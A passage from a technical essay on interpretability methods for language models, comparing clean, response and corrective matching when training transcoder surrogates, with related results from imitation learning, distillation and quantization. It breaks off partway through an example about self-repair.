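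For the doubling layer described earlier, end-to-end training allowed any two slopes whose product was 2, including −1 and −2. Clean matching allows only 1 and 2, because the intermediate value has its own target.

But a single step can still go wrong, as when Olah's transcoder for the absolute value function memorized a repeated input. The function acts on each coordinate of a vector separately, and the repeated input is p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The memorizing feature has the form

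p · ReLU(λ p·x − b),

where λ and b are learned numbers. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates shift so that they no longer fire on p.

This happens only if the training data repeats an input and the loss rewards sparsity. On p, the ordinary solution activates three features and the memorized one activates only one. If p makes up a fraction r of the data and each active feature adds s to the loss, memorizing lowers the average loss per input by about 2rs. Olah varied r and s and found that their product does control whether such features appear.

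Language models memorize some texts, and a surrogate should have features for those texts. But the surrogate may also memorize a text that the original model handles by general rules, and the clean-matching loss doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Matching the Jacobian

Suppose the memorizing feature is p · ReLU(p·x − 2). On p itself, p·x is 3, so the output is exactly p. If the first coordinate of the input drops from 1 to 0.9, the original layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1 in the first three places, but the surrogate returns 0.9 in all three if no other feature fires. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the layer's second and third outputs depend on its first input.

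The *Jacobian* of a layer describes this kind of dependence. It is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which output i changes when input j rises slightly. For the first three coordinates at p, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whereas the surrogate's has ones everywhere. Olah proposes adding the difference to the training loss:

‖J_MLP(x) − J_S(x)‖²_F

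The subscript F means that we square all the entries of the difference and add them up. In this example, that gives 6.

Computing the whole matrix for every token would be far too expensive. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has almost 17 million entries in its Jacobian. But write A for the difference between the two Jacobians, and take a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

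E‖Av‖² = E[vᵀAᵀAv] = trace(AᵀA) = ‖A‖²_F,

so it's enough to compare how the layer and the surrogate respond to a few random nudges, which backpropagation makes cheap.

In Olah's toy model, this removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the three affected coordinates were still slightly off. He calls the work very preliminary. One limit he discusses is that a transcoder can add features with large weights and strongly negative biases, which produce large gradients but barely activate, so they add little to a penalty on the sum of activations. A tanh penalty, which is closer to a count of active features, helps considerably.

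A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also take part in other features, the Jacobian will show one strong response for the active feature and nine weak ones for the rest. Olah regards the weak ones as side effects of superposition that an explanation should leave out.

Jacobian matching is also limited because it still compares the surrogate with the layer only at clean activations. If the layer computes |h| and its clean inputs are always positive, the surrogate S(u) = u has the right value and slope at every training input, so training does not add the missing feature for negative inputs.

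Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well ordinary transcoders, trained without this term, match the MLP's Jacobian in Gemma 3 4B. They found that the agreement is concentrated in what they call *neuron features*, transcoder features whose input and output directions both nearly coincide with those of a single MLP neuron. Neuron features make up over half of all feature activations in late layers. The other features mostly don't match the Jacobian. In the late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, with no training, matched the Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder.

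The other features also depend more on the random start of the training run. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random start, about 94 percent of the neuron features had a close match, compared with about 9 percent of the others. Some of the Jacobian mismatch might be the superposition blur that Olah would ignore. Still, if two runs with the same loss on the same data produce mostly different features, a target at every layer constrains the surrogate less than the sorting comparison suggests.

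### Shortcuts across layers

Olah's argument also relies on each surrogate covering a single step. But a CLT feature can write directly to much later layers, so it can produce in one nonlinear step a value that the original model needed several steps to compute.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed this themselves. They gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the circuit contains a path of seven Copenhagen features. The CLT collapses them into features at layer 1, which makes the circuit much easier to read. On average, paths from the prompt to the output took 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the per-layer circuit also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the CLT circuit leaves it out.

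To test the problem where the true mechanism is known, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a two-layer network by hand. It takes four inputs a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

e₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), e₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1), e₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), e₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1),

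and the second computes the answer from these:

o = ReLU(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ − 1).

Lange and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on all 16 possible inputs, and both kinds reconstructed every layer's output perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second transcoder reads the intermediate values e₁ to e₄, as the original model does. With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT uses no second-layer features, and eight first-layer features work as a lookup table. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs whose answer is yes and write that answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four detect that one of the pairs is equal.

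This matters when someone edits the activations between the layers. Suppose a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, so that e₁, e₃ and o are all 1. Setting e₁ to 0 changes o to 0 in the original model. In the CLT, o stays at 1 because no active feature takes e₁ as input.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because an active feature can write to additional layers with little or no increase in the penalty. If the method only limits the number of active features, the extra writing doesn't count toward the limit. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on how much a feature writes, but it uses the length of the joined vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joined length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features, each writing to one layer, would have a total length of 9. The tanh further reduces the added penalty for writing more.

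Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each layer's vector separately, or letting a feature write only to the next few layers, but had tried neither. One commenter had already tried separate penalties on CLTs for Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

Other commenters asked whether the shortcut matters. One cared about unfaithful circuits only where they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives a wrong answer, such as values between −1 and 1. The reply was that this would be a good experiment, but that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, since two programs can multiply by different methods and agree on all numbers. Another commenter asked why a single-layer circuit is a problem if a single layer can compute the whole function. Lange and colleagues answered that a CLT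 is supposed to show how the original model solved the task, and that model took two steps. On interventions, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because editing e₁ already produces the wrong prediction that the first commenter asked for, without new inputs.

### Do language models show the same bias?

The toy network has 16 inputs, so a lookup table is easy to build. In a language model, such a table might be too large to be practical, which would make the CLT more likely to learn the real intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues looked for signs of shortcuts in two models and describe the results as suggestive.

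One comparison used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders, trained in otherwise matching ways on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. One would expect this if the CLT's early features compute what later features otherwise would.

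Zhuo and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B-Base only partly agree with Lange and colleagues' account. Their CLT has a budget of 360 active features per token, which it can distribute freely over the 36 layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16. Across layers 5 to 27, the allocation closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85. The first and last layers fit Lange and colleagues' account better. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues offer the same explanation, that early features can also write to later layers while using little extra budget. The bias towards early layers is much milder here than in GPT-2 small.

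Lange and colleagues traced how much each layer's features contributed to Gemma 2 2B's top prediction. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders it grew steadily with depth. They used existing transcoders from different research groups, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

The most concrete case is the MIT software license, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer circuit combines features that promote forms of "sell" with features that fire on lists of present-tense verbs. This suggests that the prediction comes mostly from general grammar, with a correction from memorization. The CLT's circuit connects almost directly to the first two layers, which suggests pure memorization.

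Lange and colleagues then checked whether the verb-list features are real. The features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Turning the features negative made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and it had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT.

This shows that the original model responds to the verb-list direction, but it doesn't quite show that the model relies on this direction when it recites the license. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about this case and the per-layer transcoders wrong. Olah's counterexample shows that per-layer transcoders aren't a ground truth.

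### Many clean-trained surrogates at once

When a replacement model runs, each surrogate after the first reads ĥ instead of h. Its output then differs from the original's clean output by

S(ĥ) − m(h) = [S(ĥ) − m(ĥ)] + [m(ĥ) − m(h)].

The first bracket is the surrogate's error on an input it may not have seen in training. The second is the change in the original layer's output caused by upstream error, which would remain even if S matched the layer perfectly. Clean matching trains S only where ĥ = h, so it controls the first bracket only to the extent that S generalizes to other inputs. It reduces the second only by keeping upstream errors small.

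The combined effect is substantial in language models. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all twelve MLPs of GPT-2 small with transcoders, the loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23. Leaving the first and last MLPs in place reduced it to 4.06. In Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders preserved the top prediction less often than the CLT, which did so 50 percent of the time. A CLT's early features write directly to late layers, which allows shortcuts but may also give it an advantage here, because fewer surrogates feed into each other.

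Mazur and colleagues ran the equivalent test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image model that starts from noise and removes it in four steps. Each step runs the whole network on the previous step's output, so errors can build up over both layers and steps. They replaced 32 MLPs with transcoders, one for the image and one for the text prompt in each of the first 16 blocks, and left the other 41 blocks unchanged. On clean inputs, the text transcoders had errors of 0.1 to 1.1 percent of the variance, and the image transcoders had errors of 4 to 30 percent.

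With all 32 in place and no corrections, Mazur and colleagues compared the final outputs with the original's on 512 prompts, just before the step that turns them into pixels. The average cosine similarity was 0.78, where 1 means the same direction. The pictures kept their composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. They consider this good enough for circuit analysis, which seems reasonable for questions about what is in the picture but less so for questions about detail.

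### Error nodes and frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this build-up for a single prompt by storing each surrogate's error, ε = m(h) − S(h), and replacing each MLP with S(x) + ε. Every surrogate then receives its clean input. They call the result a *local replacement model*.

Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other, and the denominator that rescales the residual stream before each layer. With both fixed, the input to every feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens of the prompt and the stored errors. They draw these contributions as an *attribution graph*, in which each stored error appears as an *error node*. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

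The construction works almost by definition on the original prompt. When Mazur and colleagues used it for one of the four denoising steps at a time, the output's cosine similarity to the original was between 0.985 and 1.000, and rounding caused the remaining difference.

The share of the computation that goes through error nodes varies. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an obfuscated request to write malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They measure how much the error nodes matter with a *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt without passing through an error node. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 for a CLT and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Their *completeness score*, which gives partial credit by looking only at each node's direct inputs, was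 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders.

These scores measure how much of a prompt the features account for, not whether they capture the mechanism correctly. A graph of the Boolean toy network would have no errors and a perfect replacement score, even though the CLT skips the second layer's computation. More active features can also raise the score. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT with a JumpReLU had clearly worse reconstruction than one with a fixed ten features per layer, but a slightly higher replacement score (0.589 against 0.577). They attribute the higher score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360.

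Once someone edits a feature, the stored errors are out of date. If the edit changes a layer's input from h to h + δ, the local replacement model outputs S(h + δ) + m(h) − S(h). The correction m(h) − S(h) makes the replacement match the original layer at h, but it doesn't correct how the output changes in response to the edit. For a small δ, the remaining error is approximately (J_m − J_S)δ, which Jacobian matching would reduce.

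Freezing attention causes a similar problem. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to what followed "Aunt" the first time. The attribution graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". If an edit would have changed where the model attends, the local replacement model still uses the original attention pattern.

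### Testing the circuits by perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis and test it by editing features in the original model. They choose a group of related features, set their activations to new values (usually the negative of the originals), and calculate how this affects the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then run the original model from there on, holding those outputs and the attention patterns fixed.

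One of the clearest examples is the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the other mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 would have given 92.

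Such tests are easier to pass than they look. For each edit, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. Also, if the graph shows feature A directly exciting feature B, suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, because with frozen attention the connection is a fixed linear weight. The test becomes informative when it checks whether the effect continues from B to C and on to the output, as the graph predicts.

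Mazur and colleagues ran similar tests on the image model and had people label many of the results without knowing which edit had produced them. In one graph, a feature that fires on the word "dog" suppresses features for cats. Reversing that feature on prompts about dogs produced no cats in 36 images, as expected, since the prompts don't call for a cat. Removing the dog features alone produced one cat, and doing both produced 13.

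They also tried to correct the model's tendency to paint objects in their usual color, such as when a prompt asks for a white stop sign. The original model got the requested color in 36 percent of images. Suppressing a single feature for red raised this to 56 percent, and adding three features from the graph raised it to 82 percent. Three features chosen because they tend to fire together with the red one reached 77 percent, which isn't significantly different, though they ruined the object more often (22 percent of images against 14). So a graph can help choose what to edit, but a simpler method found edits that were nearly as effective. The edits multiplied activations by −80, far outside the range of the transcoders' training data. Transcoders replaced only the MLPs containing the edited features, so these results are better evidence about the original model than about how well a full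 set of surrogates would predict it.

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much the activations of later features changed in the original model. The graph's influence scores for pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In a related test, a feature's total influence in the graph predicted its effect on the final output better than its direct connection or its activation did. The graphs seem fairly good at identifying which features matter.

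Their most demanding test made the same change to the residual stream at one token in both the original model and the local replacement model. They made this change in three ways: by moving along a feature's encoder direction, by moving along a random direction, or by perturbing an earlier feature, which they consider closest to what happens naturally. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed values from the perturbed ones in each model and compared the two differences. They froze attention patterns in both models, so the test left out any effect of the change on those patterns.

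One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, even the best rescaling would leave 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent of the squared change unexplained. The measured error was close to that minimum, so the surrogates mostly got the size right but the direction partly wrong. Over further layers, the direction gradually got worse and the size could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happened because they froze the denominators, which normally keep the residual stream from growing too much. They froze them only in the local replacement model.

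Per-layer transcoders had cosine similarities close to the CLT's. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders than in the CLT. The CLTs with the most features had the lowest reconstruction error on clean activations, but they were slightly worse than smaller CLTs at predicting the direction of the original model's response and considerably worse at predicting its size.

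## Training on activations that earlier substitutions have changed

Training a surrogate to match the model on clean activations does not control how it behaves on inputs that other surrogates have altered. The obvious remedy is to train it on such inputs. Researchers in robotics and language model compression encountered the same problem earlier and have worked out a good deal of the theory.

### Learning to drive from an expert

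In *imitation learning*, a learner trains on situations an expert faced, each paired with the action the expert took. For example, a driving program might train on camera images from a human's laps, each paired with how the human steered at that moment. Since the human stays near the middle of the track, nearly all the images are taken from there. When the program drives and makes a small mistake, its camera shows the track from an angle for which it has few examples, so another mistake becomes more likely.

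Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound on the damage. Suppose a task has T steps, and in the situations that the expert encounters, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε per step. The chance that it departs from the expert at some point is then at most Tε. After that, its low training error guarantees nothing, and in the worst case it gets all the remaining steps wrong, of which there are at most T. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

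T · Tε = T²ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, this allows up to 10 mistakes, whereas multiplying the two gives only 0.1. Ross and colleagues cite an example that shows mistakes can grow quadratically. A program predicts each element of a sequence from the one before, and is wrong 1 percent of the time when the previous element is correct. When it has to use its own predictions, a mistake makes the following predictions wrong too, until another mistake cancels it. Over 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 mistakes instead of 1.

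Training in the situations that the learner itself gets into can improve the bound. Let ε now be the error rate in those situations, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss is then at most uTε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

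Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data of this kind. It first trains the learner on the expert's runs. The learner then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation the learner encounters with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these examples to the existing data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where the track floats in space. A program trained only on human laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help because they were all similar. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A program trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of how to get away from them.

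### From time steps to layers

In a replacement model, layers take the place of time steps. The situation is the activation ĥ that enters a layer, the expert is the original layer m, and the learner is the surrogate. Training in the expert's situations is clean matching. DAgger trains the learner on the expert's action in the learner's situation, which corresponds to m(ĥ), so it is a form of response matching.

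*Forward training*, an older method that Ross and colleagues describe, is an even closer match. It trains a separate policy for each time step, in order, on the situations that the policies already trained lead to. This is impractical for a task with thousands of steps, but many language models have only a few dozen layers.

Two details of DAgger seem worth copying. It keeps the expert's original data, which matters because a researcher who swaps in only one surrogate will give it clean inputs. A sparse surrogate that has trained only on ĥ might fit those inputs worse. DAgger also treats the collected situations as fixed data. If a response-matching loss could also adjust the upstream surrogates through ĥ, they might learn to produce inputs on which m is easy to imitate. (DAgger can also let the expert act on some of the steps while it collects data, which for a network means running a random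 mixture of original and surrogate parts.)

The guarantee itself doesn't carry over so neatly. Counting mistakes makes sense when an action is either right or wrong, but a surrogate is slightly wrong on almost every input. What matters is how these small errors grow. Let eₖ be the distance between ĥ and h at layer k. Suppose each surrogate is within ε of the original layer on the input it actually receives, and a change in an original layer's input changes its output by at most g times as much. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream,

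eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + g)eₖ + ε.

Over 18 layers, the error can reach 18ε if g is 0 and about 46ε if g is 0.1. Response matching does not reduce this extra growth, which comes from the original layers reacting to upstream errors. It helps by training the surrogate on the inputs where ε matters.

In practice the growth in error can be small. *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (2024) reports an experiment that stored the weights of one layer of the language model OPT-2.7B at low precision and left all the later layers unchanged. The relative error stayed at roughly the same level through the rest of the network.

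The analogy with driving does not hold for recovery from errors. DAgger works on the race track because the expert steers the kart back to the middle when it nears the edge. An original layer that receives a perturbed input just applies its usual function to the wrong value, so response matching trains the surrogate to reproduce the original layer's error.

Corrective matching does aim at recovery, but DAgger has nothing like it. On the track, the target m(h) would mean telling a driver at the edge to steer as the human did at the same moment of the demonstration lap, when the kart was in the middle. That would be terrible advice. It can work in a network because a layer's output is a value that later layers read, and if the value is right, they are unaffected by how the surrogate arrived at it. (In a transformer this is only partly true. The upstream error also bypasses the layer through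 the residual stream, and the target m(h) removes only the layer's reaction to it.)

### On-policy distillation

The same problem occurs when language models generate text. In *distillation*, a student model learns, usually from fixed texts, to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next token given the text so far. When the student later writes by itself, it has to continue its own text, which may contain odd choices that never occurred in training. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) extends the quadratic bound to this case, where a student that stays within ε of the teacher at each step of the teacher's texts can accumulate an error of order L²ε over L steps of its own writing.

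*On-policy distillation* applies DAgger's approach. The student generates text, and the teacher provides its next-token probabilities for that text. This is response matching with text in place of activations.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, trained compressed language models first on fixed texts and then on texts the models had generated themselves. They used four small models with weights compressed from 16 bits to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits. Distillation on fixed texts restored 82 percent of the original performance on short questions but only 35 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that need long answers. The failures look like compounding error. A compressed model with 0.6 billion parameters ended 70 percent of its MATH-500 answers in repeated phrases, compared with 12 percent for the uncompressed model. After the second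 stage of training, on the models' own texts, the average share of performance retained rose from 35 to 70 percent on MATH-500 and from 66 to 91 percent on HumanEval, a programming test.

The new inputs probably account for only part of this gain. Continuing the fixed-text training for the same number of steps helped much less, so extra training alone doesn't explain it. But the second stage also rewarded correct answers and working programs, and it reversed the direction of the KL divergence. The 0.6-billion-parameter student also had a larger model as its teacher, and at 2.79 bits it scored slightly higher than its own uncompressed version on grade-school mathematics (43.1 percent against 41.6).

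*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) reports that a teacher can perform well on its own and still give unreliable guidance on text that a student has begun, and it proposes training the teacher on such text first. This makes sense if the goal is a capable student. If the goal is an explanation, however, retraining the teacher would change the model being explained. The right target is m(ĥ), even when it is useless for the task, because the researcher wants to know what the original layer does with ĥ.

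### Two targets in quantization

*Quantization* stores a model's weights at low precision to save memory. At 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values. Many methods work layer by layer, choosing rounded weights that reproduce each layer's output on a small sample of text called the calibration data. The input to layer 20 then carries errors from the 19 rounded layers before it, so anyone quantizing a model has the same choice between clean and perturbed activations as someone training a stack of surrogates.

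Let W be a layer's original weight matrix and Q its rounded version. X holds the clean inputs to the layer, with one column per token, and X_q holds the inputs that arrive after the previous layers have been rounded. Response matching minimizes

‖WX_q − QX_q‖²,

and corrective matching minimizes

‖WX − QX_q‖².

Cha, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CoreQ*, describe WX_q as the standard target, which the popular method GPTQ uses. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *GPTAQ*, changed it to WX, as does *Quantization Error Propagation* (2025). Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReQuant*, use the corrective target too, to revise weights that another method has already rounded. (The notation can be confusing: X with a tilde means the clean input in *GPTAQ* but the perturbed one in *ReQuant*.)

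If Q could take any value, response matching would simply return Q = W. Corrective matching would return

W* = WX X_qᵀ(X_q X_qᵀ)⁻¹.

This formula gives the corrective slope of 2.5 for the doubling layer described earlier, so the corrective target changes a layer's weights even when rounding isn't the reason.

The reported gains are often large. Li and colleagues measured *perplexity* on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower values are better.

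| Model | Bits per weight / activation | Original | Response target (GPTQ) | Corrective target (GPTAQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 / 4 | 1.44 | 5.82 | 3.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 / 4 | 2.85 | 9.44 | 6.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4 / 4 | 3.32 | 3.71 | 3.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 / 4 | 5.47 | 32.6 | 11.2 |

Where the response target already works well, as for Llama 2 70B, little error is left to correct. Li and colleagues also separated the effects of the two kinds of error on Llama 3 8B. Plain rounding gave a perplexity of 9.91. Adjusting only for the layer's own rounding errors reduced it to 7.80, adjusting only for inherited errors to 7.97, and adjusting for both to 7.36.

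*Quantization Error Propagation* adds a strength α between 0 and 1 that sets how far the target moves from WX_q to WX, with a default of one half. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, found that the correction improved perplexity in 53 of the 60 published comparisons. All seven exceptions were at 2 bits, where perplexity was above 1,000 with or without the correction. Half strength can work better than full strength. For Llama 2 7B at 3 bits, *Quantization Error Propagation* reports a perplexity of 10.88 without correction, 7.90 at half strength and 8.17 at full strength.

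Cha and colleagues explain this as overfitting. The correction is an estimate from limited calibration data, so applying it in full also applies its noise. In their idealized model, the expected excess error is

(1 − α)²G + α²V,

where G measures the size of the ideal correction and V the noise in the estimate. The best strength is G/(G + V), which is below 1 whenever there is any noise.

G and V can't be observed directly, so CoreQ substitutes a quantity that can be. It splits the inherited error W(X − X_q) into a part that some change to the layer's weights could reproduce and a remainder. For each layer, it sets α to the first part's share of the total. On Llama 3 8B with 3-bit weights, this gave an average perplexity of 16.5 over five runs, compared with 24.7 for the same rounding procedure with α = 0. GPTAQ, which corrects at full strength, averaged 33.5, but its runs varied so much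 that it isn't clearly worse than GPTQ at 24.8.

For a linear layer, the reproducible part of the error also measures how much compensation the layer could learn. A sparse nonlinear surrogate can reproduce different parts of the error, so the formula wouldn't apply to it directly.

### When compensation lowers the error

Guo asks when such a correction is guaranteed to help. Two errors meet at the output of a rounded layer: the inherited error A = W(X − X_q) and the effect of the layer's own rounding, B = EX_q, where E is the rounding error in the weights. Without correction, the layer's output misses the target WX by A − B. Let A′ be the part of A that a change in the layer's weights could cancel. A correction of strength α removes αA′, so the miss becomes A − αA′ − B. Now define

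d = ‖A′‖² and c = ⟨A′, B⟩.

Here d is the size of the correctable error, and c is its inner product with the rounding effect. A positive c means that the two errors partly cancel. Guo shows that the correction changes the squared error by

−α(2 − α)d + 2αc,

so for any α above 0, the correction leaves the error no larger exactly when 2c ≤ (2 − α)d.

If we use single numbers again, with an inherited error of 1 that is fully correctable, then d = 1 and c equals the rounding effect B.

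- If B = 0.3, the miss is 0.7 without correction and −0.3 with full correction. The correction helps, and 2c = 0.6 is below the limit of 1.
- If B = 0.9, the two errors nearly cancel and the miss is only 0.1. Full correction removes the inherited error and leaves −0.9.
- If B = 0.6, the miss is 0.4. Full correction makes it worse, at −0.6, but half strength reduces it to −0.1. The limit for half strength is 1.5, and 2c is 1.2.

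The condition compares both versions on the same layer input and assumes that the correction doesn't change the rounding error. Guo measured c/d in two small language models with the correction at half strength, where it would do harm if c/d exceeded 0.75. The ratio never exceeded 0.07, so this kind of near-cancellation seems to be rare in single layers.

A whole network is harder to analyze, because a correction in one layer changes the inputs of all the later ones. Guo works out the simplest case exactly. The network multiplies its input x by W1 and then by W2, and rounding adds independent random errors r1 and r2 to the weights, each with mean 0 and variance σ². (Adding a random offset before rounding and subtracting it afterwards gives errors like this, which don't depend on the weight.) With a correction of strength α in the second layer, the output is wrong by

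(1 − α)W2r1x + r2(W1 + r1)x,

and the average of its square is

x²σ²[(1 − α)²W2² + W1² + σ²].

If x = W1 = W2 = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the average squared error is 0.0201 without correction, 0.0126 at half strength and 0.0101 at full strength. Full correction leaves only the second layer's rounding error. Guo proves a similar result for linear networks of any depth. Under comparable assumptions about the rounding errors, correction at any strengths between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, does not increase the average squared output error.

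### A guarantee that fails

*Quantization Error Propagation* also gave a stronger guarantee, which covered any fixed rounding errors and not just the average over random ones. Guo refutes it with the same two-layer network. Both weights and the input are 1, and rounding adds 0.1 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Without correction, the output is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, close to the correct value of 1. With full correction, the second layer's target weight is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909. The same rounding error reduces it to 0.809, so the output is 0.89 and its error is eleven times as large as without correction.

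The published proof correctly shows that the correction shrinks the inherited error. It then concludes that the difference between the inherited error and the rounding effect must also shrink, which doesn't follow when the two were canceling each other.

Real rounding methods don't hold the rounding error fixed, but Guo found that they can fail too. Suppose weights can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and three layers with weights 1.4, 2 and 0.72 turn an input of 1 into 2.016. Rounding each layer separately gives weights of 1, 2 and 1, and the output is 2. Now suppose each later weight is chosen to compensate for earlier rounding. The first weight still becomes 1. The second layer originally output 2.8, so its weight becomes 3 to get close to that. The third layer would need a weight of 0.672 to output 2.016, but this rounds to 1, so the output is 3. The correction improved the second layer's output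 but made the final output much worse.

With ReLU units, even the guarantee for random errors fails. In one of Guo's examples, the second layer's unit receives −0.25 in the original network, so it outputs 0. When the first layer's rounding error makes the middle value too large, the larger value amplifies the second layer's rounding noise, but it also pushes the unit's input further below zero, which helps keep the unit off. The correction moves the input back to −0.25, which lets more of that noise through and raises the average squared error from 0.0056 to 0.0082.

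The correction can also fail when no unit switches on or off. All the calibration tokens share one weight matrix, so a correction that reduces the error on some tokens may increase it on others. If a unit is off for the tokens that improve and on for those that get worse, only the increase in error affects the output.

Guo also tested the correction on two real models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, with 4-bit weights. At half strength, the correction gave lower perplexity than no correction in all twelve combinations of model, test text and calibration sample. The gains were modest. On Wikipedia text, for example, perplexity fell from 12.64 to 12.32 for Qwen3-8B and from 8.26 to 8.03 for Llama 3 8B.

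Choosing the strength separately for each part of the network was less reliable. One rule picked the strength that gave the lowest loss for the full network on a selection text, and a simpler rule compared only the part's own outputs. On Llama 3 8B, with about 4,000 tokens of selection text, the full-network rule gave a loss per token 0.021 lower than the simpler rule on that text but 0.075 higher on a novel. Compensation fits the errors in a particular sample, and some of that fit doesn't carry over to other text.

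### The right output or the right mechanism

People who quantize a model want to preserve its outputs, and they usually don't care whether the rounded layers help explain the original ones. A surrogate is meant to help explain the original layers. In the earlier two-layer network, the first weight is 1.1 instead of the original 1. The corrected second weight is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, which makes the product exactly 1 and fully meets the goal of quantization.

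Like the slope of 2.5 for the doubling layer, the corrected weight is wrong as an explanation, because the original second weight is 1. Response matching would have kept the weight at 1. The replacement model's output would then be 10 percent too high, but the error would be visible and could be traced to the layer that caused it.

The quantization results are therefore a reason not to choose surrogates by their outputs. Corrected models usually have better perplexity, so a researcher who compares training methods by KL divergence or cross-entropy degradation will tend to pick the one that compensates. These results don't show how much compensation transcoders learn, but researchers can test this by giving the same surrogates clean and perturbed inputs.

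### Self-repair

Another objection to training on perturbed activations, even with response matching, is that a perturbed run can trigger behavior that never occurs in a normal one. The best-known example is *self-repair*, where later layers compensate for an ablated part. In the circuit for the Mary and John sentence, when a researcher ablates the attention heads that normally copy the name, other heads that had contributed little copy it instead. A surrogate trained on such runs may use some of its limited features to represent these backups, and the explanation will then include parts that play almost no role when the model processes ordinary text.

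However, interventional claims are about runs in which activations have been changed. Someone who says the model answered "Mary" because of a particular head usually means that it would have answered differently without that head. If the model has a backup for that head, this may be false, and a surrogate that leaves out the backup will give the wrong prediction.

For example, suppose one layer normally writes the value a = 1 in favor of the right answer, and a later layer adds 0.7·ReLU(1 − a). In normal runs the later layer adds nothing. If a researcher ablates the first layer, a becomes 0, the later layer adds 0.7, and the total falls from 1 to 0.7.

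- With clean matching, the later layer's surrogate can output 0 everywhere and fit its training data perfectly. It predicts that the ablation will reduce the total to 0.
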